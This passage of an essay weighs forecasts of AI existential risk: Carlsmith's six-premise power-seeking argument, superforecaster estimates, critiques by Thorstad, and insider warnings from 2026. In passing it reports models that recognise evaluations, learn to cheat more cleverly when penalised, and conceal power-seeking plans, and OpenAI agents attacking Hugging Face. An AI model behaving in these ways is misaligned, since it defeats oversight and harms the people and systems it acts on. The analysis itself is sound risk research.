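In the rapid world, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100. The typical expert attributed about two thirds of the danger to AI in that world and about 30% in the slow one. Experts in the 2022 tournament had given a 12% chance of the same kind of AI catastrophe, without any assumption about speed. The panel's members come from a wider range of fields, though, so the two figures don't show whether experts have become less worried.

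Superforecasters no longer give lower risk estimates than experts on every question. The panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters were most often thinking of cyberattacks and of errors caused by AI in critical infrastructure. Since superforecasters think such an event is likely, their low estimates for extinction don't come from a general faith in technology. This forecast will also be much easier to check. If such an event does happen, superforecasters and experts both think there is an even chance that it will happen by 2035.

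### Whether underestimating AI means underestimating the danger

The Institute has concluded that the median expert on its panel still seems to be underestimating AI progress. Those who warn of extinction could argue that if experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, they have probably underestimated its danger too. The obvious reply is that someone can misjudge when AI will win a gold medal in mathematics and still be right that such an AI won't kill everybody.

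The tournament's figures give this reply considerable support. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060, so superforecasters already thought it more likely than not that such systems would exist well before 2100. For the route on which only advanced AI could cause extinction, the estimate has two factors:

P(extinction by 2100) = P(advanced AI by 2100) × P(extinction | advanced AI)

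If the first factor is already above 50%, raising it to 100% can at most double the result, from 0.38% to 0.76%, which is still only about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement must therefore lie in the second factor, which no benchmark has tested. This calculation is approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

However, the two factors are not independent of each other, because a faster arrival may make the same technology more dangerous. Both the optimists and the pessimists on the 2026 panel wrote that rapid progress raises the risk, since governments and societies have less time to adapt. The median expert thought the rapid world five times as dangerous as the slow one. Anyone who accepts that judgment can't treat an error about capabilities as irrelevant. Suppose, ignoring everything in between, that an expert gives the rapid world a 20% chance.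 Her overall estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 is then

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If she realises that she has underestimated progress and raises the 20% to 50%, her estimate rises to 6%. Even if she becomes certain of rapid progress, her estimate can't exceed 10% unless she also changes her mind about how dangerous the rapid world is. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by the same factor of five would give 1.9%, much nearer to the AI experts' figure. A factor of five is generous, though, because 0.38% wasn't an estimate for a slow world.

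An outsider who has been relying on low estimates should therefore raise them somewhat, because AI has improved so fast. The size of the increase depends on how much harder AI is to control when it arrives early, and the experts have no track record on that question. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That is a political forecast, and Tetlock found that even specialists did little better than chance at forecasting politics.

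More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he affirms it, the experts will again have been closer to the truth about AI progress, though both groups thought it unlikely.

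## What can philosophers and generalists add?

Superforecasters and AI experts disagree most about how dangerous advanced AI would be once it existed, and nobody has a track record of predicting that. Estimates of this danger have to come from arguments, and philosophers and generalists wrote many of the best-known ones. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote one of the most detailed while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early research on AI safety. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides the argument into six premises, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities. It was part of a series of Open Philanthropy investigations, but Carlsmith wrote in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that the views were his own.

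### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also understand what they could do if they gained power over people. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all six concern the period up to 2070:

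1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
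6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

His first probabilities for the premises give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. The result is not a probability of extinction, because AI systems could take power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services, and leave people alive.

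The first premise is mainly technical, and Carlsmith relied on expert opinion and earlier research by others at Open Philanthropy. He invited readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. The second premise is partly economic. He gave it a 20% chance of being false because companies might do the same work with collections of specialised programs that don't make plans.

The third premise is the most technical, and Carlsmith's estimate for it depends on careful wording. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, whatever the situation. But a system is safe in practice if it behaves well in the situations it actually encounters, and its developers can limit those. That is an easier task, but he found its difficulty much harder to judge. Developers would also notice many faults in testing, unless the system hid them. He therefore gave the premise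 a probability of only 40%.

Premises 4 and 5 are mostly about society. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, and companies have good reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he is pessimistic about international cooperation and thinks less responsible companies would pressure the others. He also points out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so a disaster on that scale could still fall far short of ending human control.

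Assessing the sixth premise requires only a careful statement of what would count as a catastrophe and why, not a forecast. Someone who thinks the AI systems in charge would create a good future might reject the premise.

### Changing one premise

Halving the probability of any premise halves the total, but raising one can change it less. If Carlsmith became certain of the first premise, his total would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%.

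In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A change to a single premise could have produced that increase only if the third or the fifth had risen from 40% to at least 78%. Smaller changes to several premises could also have produced it. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

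Some reviewers thought the method makes the total too low. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, so every extra premise tends to lower the product. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, but if caution reduces each figure to 80%, the product falls to 26%. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when judging later ones. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the argument should be reversed, so that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right.

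Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, as he admits, because he was already used to the six-premise version. But using fewer premises can make it easy to miss that a conclusion depends on many things at once. It is better to estimate the conclusion with both few and many premises, and investigate any large difference.

### What the reviewers and superforecasters thought

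Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews, and twelve reviewers let it publish their estimates. Soares gave the highest overall probability, more than 77%, and the philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, 0.00002%, or one in five million. The median was about 3%. All twelve had read the same careful argument, but the highest estimate was almost four million times the lowest.

Four of the reviewers were academic philosophers: Thorstad, Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace. Three of them scored the last premise, which is the most philosophical, and gave it between 80% and 98%. On the difficulty of alignment, the four gave estimates from 0.1% to 65%. The group is tiny, but its members agreed most on the premise closest to their training.

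In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's tournaments, also asked superforecasters to score the premises. They first worked alone, then questioned each other on a shared platform and made final forecasts in May. Carlsmith reports the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The last column shows what his own 5.1% would become if he adopted the superforecasters' figure for that row's premise and kept his own figures for the rest.

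| Premise | Kind of question | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's total with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | Technical | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives | Economic and technical | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | Mainly technical | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | Mainly social | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Loss of human power | Mainly social | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
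| 6. Existential catastrophe | Ethics and careful wording | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technical half of the argument. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But they were far more confident that people would prevent or contain the damage, and the fifth premise made the largest difference.

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to only 0.2%, but when asked about all the premises together, they said 1%. Multiplying medians doesn't always give the median of people's own products. Suppose one person gives two premises probabilities of 100% and 30%, a second gives them 30% and 100%, and a third gives both 30%. Each premise has a median of 30%, so the medians multiply to 9%, but the three people's own products are 30%, 30% and 9%, with a median of 30%. The many-premise format may also have influenced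 the superforecasters' answers. Either way, their direct answer of 1% is probably the better guide to what they believed.

They also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those answers imply a 2.4% risk from that route alone. The longer period probably explains some of the difference from 1%.

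Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, their record on long-range questions is short, and he already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. Because he largely expected their lower figures, seeing them should have reduced his estimate, but not by much. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters' figures will be lower, and would rise to 16% if they turned out to be higher. To be consistent, that person must fall to 8% if the figures are lower, because 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 8% = 10%. Carlsmith was also reluctant to defer on the sixth premise, which he regards as largely a matter of philosophy.

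### Cotra's dates for advanced AI

The best known of Open Philanthropy's investigations into AI timelines was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, another generalist at the foundation. Using the human brain as a guide, she tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She then estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for that much computation. Her median estimate was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 two years later.

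Almost every input belonged to some specialty. Neuroscientists know most about how much computation a brain performs, on which Carlsmith had written a separate report. ML researchers know more about how much training a machine might need to match the brain. Hardware engineers are the people to ask about the price of computing, and economists about what companies will spend.

Large errors in these inputs shift the forecast date relatively little, because the computation available to the biggest projects has grown exponentially. If, for illustration, it grows tenfold every four years, a thousandfold error about the amount needed moves the date by only 12 years. Assuming that computation alone is enough would be a more serious mistake if progress depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

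As of late 2026, both of Cotra's dates are still in the future, so nobody can check them. But AI researchers' forecasts for machines that can do every task have since moved in her direction, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2042 by December 2024. The milestones differ, and the agreement doesn't prove either date correct. Still, Cotra, a generalist who combined several specialties, originally gave an earlier date than the specialists did two years later, and even that date now looks late, if anything.

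### Whether everyone is a trespasser

Carlsmith and Cotra both wrote about fields in which they had not trained. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) considers when this is a problem. It defines experts as people with enough evidence to answer their field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Trespassers judge questions in a field where they lack at least one of these. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this and found no such effect.

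Many questions belong to more than one field, and Ballantyne calls these hybridized. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, takes evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will cause human extinction is at least as mixed a question, so a computer scientist who confidently scores all of Carlsmith's premises trespasses just as a philosopher does. Some critics think specialists should have written reports like Carlsmith's, but a specialist would also have had to judge premises outside their field, though different ones.

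The charge still matters when it applies to everyone, and Ballantyne concludes that people should be much less confident about hybridized questions. He allows that investigating another field's questions can be reasonable even when holding a firm opinion about them would not be. Carlsmith roughly followed this advice when he asked readers to hold his numbers very lightly and took comments on earlier drafts from ML researchers such as Jacob Steinhardt and Jared Kaplan. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* makes the related point that collaboration can take the place of a polymath. Engineers and climatologists can plan a renewable electricity grid together without any of them mastering both fields.

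Which field a question belongs to is also not always clear. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks why questions about religion should belong to philosophers when clergy and sociologists study it too. He argues that, in practice, communities of people who recognise one another as experts decide who counts as an expert. So neither ML researchers nor AI safety researchers can claim the question of whether AI will cause extinction just because they formed a field around part of it.

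Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think outsiders can justify trespassing on other fields more often than most philosophers allow, but only if they have a good sense of when and to whom to defer. This is a more useful test than whether someone has a degree in the right subject. Carlsmith passes it on his first premise, where he consulted people who had studied AI timelines. The test is hard to apply to his fifth premise, because nobody is clearly the right person to defer to about whether humanity would regain control.

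### Clear arguments and true premises

Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, distinguishes strong from weak moral experts, a distinction much like Goldman's. Strong moral experts know which premises are true, while weak ones can only reliably work out what follows from various plausible premises. He argues that philosophers are well placed to be weak experts and that this is enough to help the public, because people can then see what each position commits them to.

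Carlsmith's report helps in the same way with a question that is mostly about facts. Readers can replace any probability they disagree with and see how the result changes. The report also showed where he and the superforecasters disagreed, which comparing their overall estimates of 5% and 1% could not have done. ML researchers could have written down the premises too, but philosophers are trained to notice when two people use "aligned" in different senses, or when a conclusion needs a step that nobody has stated.

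But a valid argument can have false premises, and stating a premise clearly gives no reason to believe it. The premise "The damage will grow until humanity loses power" is clear enough, yet Thorstad gave it 0.5% and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it 95%. Working out who is right takes evidence about how AI systems behave and how governments respond to disasters, which philosophical training doesn't provide. Multiplying six guesses to get 5.1% can also make the answer look more like a measurement than it is.

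Philosophers have a better claim to be believed about the sixth premise. Lohmar (2021) argues in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* that they are more reliable than the average person on moral questions. Someone who spends weeks thinking about a hard moral decision is usually better placed to make it afterwards. Moral philosophers have spent far longer on such questions, and they have training in argument and colleagues who look for mistakes. Lohmar accepts that this doesn't make them as reliable as doctors or engineers are in their own fields.

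If the superforecasters deferred to the philosophers and raised the sixth premise from 40% to 95%, the product of their estimates would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%, still a tenth of Carlsmith's. Carlsmith also says he hadn't thought about that premise very much, so his 95% is less authoritative than it looks. Readers who care only about whether humans keep control can stop at the fifth premise.

### Philosophy that lowers the estimate

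Philosophers have also attacked the arguments for AI risk. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) criticises the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this idea in the 1960s, arguing that if designing machines is an intellectual task, then a machine better than humans at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and so on. Bostrom and another philosopher, David Chalmers, later defended versions of it.

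Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence but doubts that its growth would then stay explosive. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows that much in less than 18 months and then heads towards infinity. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 forecast that extrapolated world population growth and concluded that the population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

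Bostrom's own equation shows what the dispute is about:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

Suppose AI systems do the design work, so that effort grows in step with their intelligence. If the difficulty of making further improvements stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, growth is even faster. If it rises in step with intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows only linearly. Whether a singularity occurs therefore depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

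Thorstad cites evidence that new ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Physical limits and bottlenecks also slow progress. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the last tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Chalmers had argued that small differences in design ability produce large differences in results, with Alan Turing's early work on computers as his example. Thorstad replies that a single case from the start of a field, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that growth would continue for long.

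These are good reasons to doubt an explosion without limit, but they count less against a shorter one. Chips kept improving at the same pace for decades despite the 18-fold fall in productivity, because the industry spent so much more on research. Cheap AI researchers could have a similar effect for a while. Thorstad's evidence from games is also open to challenge. He notes that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, but these ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds. Whether progress looks explosive therefore depends partly on the scale.

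Carlsmith's argument also doesn't depend on a singularity, since he deliberately put little emphasis on self-improvement or sudden leaps. Slower growth mainly gives people more time to correct mistakes, which matters most for the fifth premise. If Thorstad persuaded a reader to halve the probability of that premise, Carlsmith's total would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%.

A later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), addresses the central argument in Carlsmith's case. It separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first doesn't establish the third. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the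 law. An AI would have to care remarkably little about the consequences to pursue power even when that meant humans losing control.

Defenders of the third claim point to training failures. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such agents are very simple and that language models understand far more about what people want. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused on ordinary moral grounds.

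This experiment is weak evidence, because a system can answer a moral question correctly and still act on other goals. Thorstad acknowledges that a system planning to disempower humanity would have a reason to conceal it. An older OpenAI model could already explain why harming people is wrong, yet OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But that attack was very far from an attempt to take permanent control of the world, and Thorstad is right that no known training failure comes close to such an attempt.

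Thorstad's criticism should lower the probabilities that people assign to the third and fourth premises if they had accepted them because power is useful for almost any goal. If the third fell from 40% to 10%, Carlsmith's total would be 1.3%. But when an argument is refuted, readers should return to the probability they assigned before they heard it, which may be well above zero. Thorstad's own 0.1% for the third premise requires a positive reason to expect alignment to be easy, and the fact that clever models answer moral questions well is only part of such a reason.

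### Warnings older than computers

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler warned in a New Zealand newspaper that machines would one day rule over humanity. Some critics see this as a problem for people who now claim technical grounds for expecting disaster. They reason that if Victorians could make the argument, it can't depend on knowledge of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and may express little more than an old unease about thinking machines.

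The usual reply compares Butler to Leonardo da Vinci, who believed people could build flying machines even though he didn't understand aerodynamics. But the Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane still depended partly on engineering. Later knowledge can show how likely a danger is, even if an old argument already showed that it was possible. For instance, Carlsmith's third premise depends partly on the fact, which Butler couldn't have known, that developers select systems for their measurable behaviour without directly controlling their goals.

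The objection is stronger against people who are nearly certain of disaster. Suppose that general reasoning of the kind available to Butler justifies a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. To reach 50%, someone needs further evidence that is 19 times as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't. To reach 95%, the evidence has to be 361 times as likely. Anyone who gives such a figure should be able to say which facts about modern AI provide that evidence. But a sceptic who starts from the same 5% and ends at 0.1% also needs evidence, about 53 times as likely if disaster isn't coming as if it is, and should be able to say what it is.

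## Do incentives and selection weaken the testimony?

A person's estimate of AI risk, whether 0.1% or 50%, may be influenced by what they earn, whom they work with and why they entered their field, as well as by facts about AI. Incentives can change what a person says or believes. Selection changes who becomes an expert, so a whole field can lean one way even if every member is honest. Both problems affect every group whose opinion on AI risk might deserve weight.

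### People who earn their living from AI

ML researchers have obvious reasons to play down the danger. Their salaries, grants and reputations depend on AI, and few people want to believe that their life's work could kill everyone. People who find AI alarming may also have avoided the profession. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares write in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that this selection could lower researchers' estimates of the risk, but that knowing the technical difficulties could raise them. Hinton seems to have felt some pressure. He said he could talk freely about the risks of AI only after he left Google, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

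About half of the conference authors gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a chance of 10% or more, which they probably would not have done if the pressure to play down the risk were very strong. Their private estimates may be higher still. But respondents risk nothing by filling in a questionnaire, and some researchers may like to think that their work could decide humanity's fate. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

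Business leaders have more money at stake. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI and sells more of them when AI companies build faster. In September 2026 he complained that Hinton's predictions were all wrong and that his figure for extinction had no basis in science or research. Huang has a point about the figure. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) recalls that Hinton himself once told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Hinton replied to Huang that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that the danger was real, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't support 10% in particular, because people would also refuse to get in if the chance were 1%.

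Staff at AI companies face the opposite accusation. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics think talk of extinction makes the companies' products seem all-powerful. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. Some cynics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* add that the largest companies want regulation that would keep out new competitors.

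Both motives are plausible, but people with those motives should warn that the technology is immensely powerful while saying that the company can be trusted with it. Hubinger instead wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that developers carry on despite the risk partly because of commercial incentives, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Someone trying to win over future shareholders would be unlikely to say either of these things. Both statements could still be a show of candour, but if self-interest can explain boasts and confessions equally well, neither is much evidence of it.

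### People who study the danger

Most philosophers of religion believe in God, although most philosophers don't. Perhaps the specialists know good arguments that their colleagues don't. But believers are also probably keener than atheists to spend a career on the subject. A poll of philosophers of religion is therefore a poor guide to what philosophers in general think, and the specialists' agreement is weak evidence that God exists.

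AI safety researchers are in the same position. Someone who thinks AI is harmless will rarely devote a career to preventing the harm, and someone who reaches that view while working in the field has a reason to leave. The safety leaders' median estimate of 25% would therefore be higher than other researchers' even if studying the danger taught them nothing. They may still be right, and like philosophers of religion, they know their field's arguments better than almost anyone. An outsider can learn more from the people whose views changed after they entered the field than from counting the opinions of everyone in it.

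A lecture at Harvard in March 2026 illustrates how much self-selection can matter. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

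Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. But Kestin and Soares had told the audience to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates, and AI had advanced since 2023.

Another question in the Harvard survey allows a cleaner comparison because earlier polls used exactly the same wording. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The difference is probably mainly due to self-selection, since people already worried about AI are more likely to attend a talk on a book with that title. Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain the audience's alarm, because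 those who already knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates before the talk as those who had barely heard them.

After the event the median rose to between 60% and 80%. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The groups are tiny, and Soares helped to write the study of his own lecture. Still, the newcomers' move towards the speaker is unsurprising. They might have moved the other way after an hour with LeCun, and an outsider who has heard one persuasive expert should allow for that.

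### People who pay for the research

Thorstad was a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute when he announced a blog about views and practices in effective altruism that he disliked. *New blog* (Thorstad 2022) also listed many things he liked. In 2023, he argued on the blog that the movement's money distorts research in three ways.

Donors can give a subject more prestige than its scholarship deserves. They have set up institutes at leading universities and offered $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium. Money also affects what academics study, because young academics who would rather work on something else take research-only posts on existential risk when those are the good jobs on offer. Finally, money can affect opinions. Some scholars may try to please their funders, but money can have this effect even when everyone is sincere, because funders notice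 and reward work they find convincing.

Longtermist donors also pay for surveys of expert opinion, so they influence what outsiders know about the experts as well as what the experts study. That matters because rewording a survey question can double the median answer.

Defenders of the donors reply that funding research on a question doesn't determine the answer. Thorstad's case shows that the donors didn't want only alarming answers. He started his blog while working at an institute that effective altruists had helped to create, and when Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of Carlsmith's report, it published Thorstad's estimate of one in five million alongside Soares's 77%.

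This is a good reply to the claim that donors buy conclusions, but it doesn't answer the worry about topics. Suppose 10 of 100 scholars think AI is very dangerous. Donors pay those 10 to write five papers each on the danger, while the other 90 write one each. A reader who counts papers will find that about 36% are on the danger, although only 10% of the scholars think AI is very dangerous and nobody has changed their mind. AI companies spend far more on AI research than longtermists do, and all three distortions apply to their money as well.

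### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade. He denied that his post was a marketing stunt. According to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, the post had more than 150 million views within two days, and by then a senior Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

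Coxon gave up money to speak out. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but accusing a company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise the value of its shares. His sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right, because people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

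Coxon's first-hand knowledge is narrower than his conclusion. He spent three years training models at the two companies, and he says that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them and that executives express fears in private that they soften for the press. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives this some support, reporting that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried to Axios reporters over several months, though frightened employees may be keener than others to talk to reporters. But Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He expected the pressure to lead to that later, which is a forecast, as it would be from anyone else.

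A single resignation is also weaker evidence than its publicity suggests. Suppose the leading companies employ 5,000 researchers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in alarm during the year even if there is nothing to fear. The chance that at least one does so is then more than 99%. Outsiders would learn more from the rate of such resignations and how it compares with the rate in other risky industries.

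Marks claimed more broadly that senior employees at AI companies tend to be more concerned than junior ones. If so, the people with the most information are the most concerned. But some OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021 partly because of disagreements about safety, so Anthropic's longest-serving employees may be those who were most worried when they arrived. A survey that recorded when staff joined and what they believed at the time could show whether senior employees grew more concerned as they learned more or were already more concerned when they joined.

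Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% in a reply backing Coxon. He added that the risk from present models is low and that he fears a superintelligence emerging from AI systems that improve themselves. His job gives him unusual knowledge of present models, but his figure is about systems that no one has studied.

The next day Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC asked Hinton about the figure of more than 10%. He said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, then called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. He was reacting to a number someone else had chosen, and he might also have accepted 5% or 20%. He wasn't simply copying Hubinger, though, because in 2023 he had already spoken of a 10% chance of catastrophe. By October 2026 his own range for extinction was 10% to 20%, but over the next few decades. The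 same probability within a single decade is a more alarming claim, and his answer to an interviewer's question is weak evidence that he had thought about the difference.

A day after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Paul Christiano said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Criticising the organisation he had just joined did not obviously benefit him. However, he also runs an alignment nonprofit, whose work matters more if the danger is real.

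Christiano's testimony is the most informative of the four because his views have changed. In an interview a few years before his 2026 lectures, Patel described Christiano's timelines as relatively modest, with a 15% chance of very advanced AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040 (*Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*). In a series of lectures in November 2026, Christiano said that if people built AI as fast as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip (text published in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He told one audience that most people in the room would most likely die in an accident caused by AI.

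The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with much of this, writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described nearly the same world in 2016. So Christiano has mainly changed the date. He does cite some new evidence about goals, including models that learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating, and the attack on Hugging Face. But his statements are stronger evidence that AI is advancing faster than he expected than they are that advanced AI would take over.

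### How many independent witnesses there were

The four witnesses are connected. Coxon and Hubinger were colleagues. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and in 2016 he co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano's November lectures are named after Hinton, who helped moderate the event, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, has followed Christiano's work for over a decade and calls him one of the most calibrated people he has met.

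None of this suggests that anyone was dishonest, but as Goldman warned, agreement counts for less among people who share their sources. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious, and one warning would triple the odds. Four independent warnings would raise her estimate to about 95%. If each warning after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.2, because the people giving the warnings have so much in common, her estimate should rise to only about 56%. That is still a large change, but most of it comes from the first warning.

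Company insiders do at least see unreleased models. VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless to ignore people with that access, but they also call the warnings vague and impossible to validate. Both points are fair. Test results that outsiders could inspect would add far more evidence than further statements of fear from insiders. Christiano himself asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

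### Objections to the claim itself

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the substance of the warnings rather than to anyone's motives. She told CNN that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible evidence could prove it wrong, and that unfalsifiable claims resemble religious arguments.

Her objection is strong against a bare figure such as 10% within ten years, because surviving the decade would hardly count against it. It is weaker against forecasts with short deadlines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Suppose an outsider trusts Christiano exactly as much as a sceptic who puts the chance at 1%. If the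 year passes without a slowdown and no such system appears, the outsider's confidence in Christiano should fall from 50% to 40%. If he repeats the forecast and it fails three years running, that confidence should fall to about 23%. This tests only his view of how fast AI is advancing, not his view of what a superintelligence would do.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, also has a doctorate in microbiology, so he can judge the biological route to extinction better than most people on either side. He told CNN that designing a lethal virus is only the first step. He compared making one to building a Lego model without instructions, because the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and said that if it were easy, drug design would be easy too. He added that recipes for chemical weapons are already on the internet. Laws and supply controls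 have kept such weapons rare.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, answered that a smarter AI could trick a human into doing the laboratory work, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares suggested it could use an automated laboratory. But he thinks the details of any one route hardly matter, because a superintelligence would find methods nobody has imagined. Xing calls this kind of argument "handwaving".

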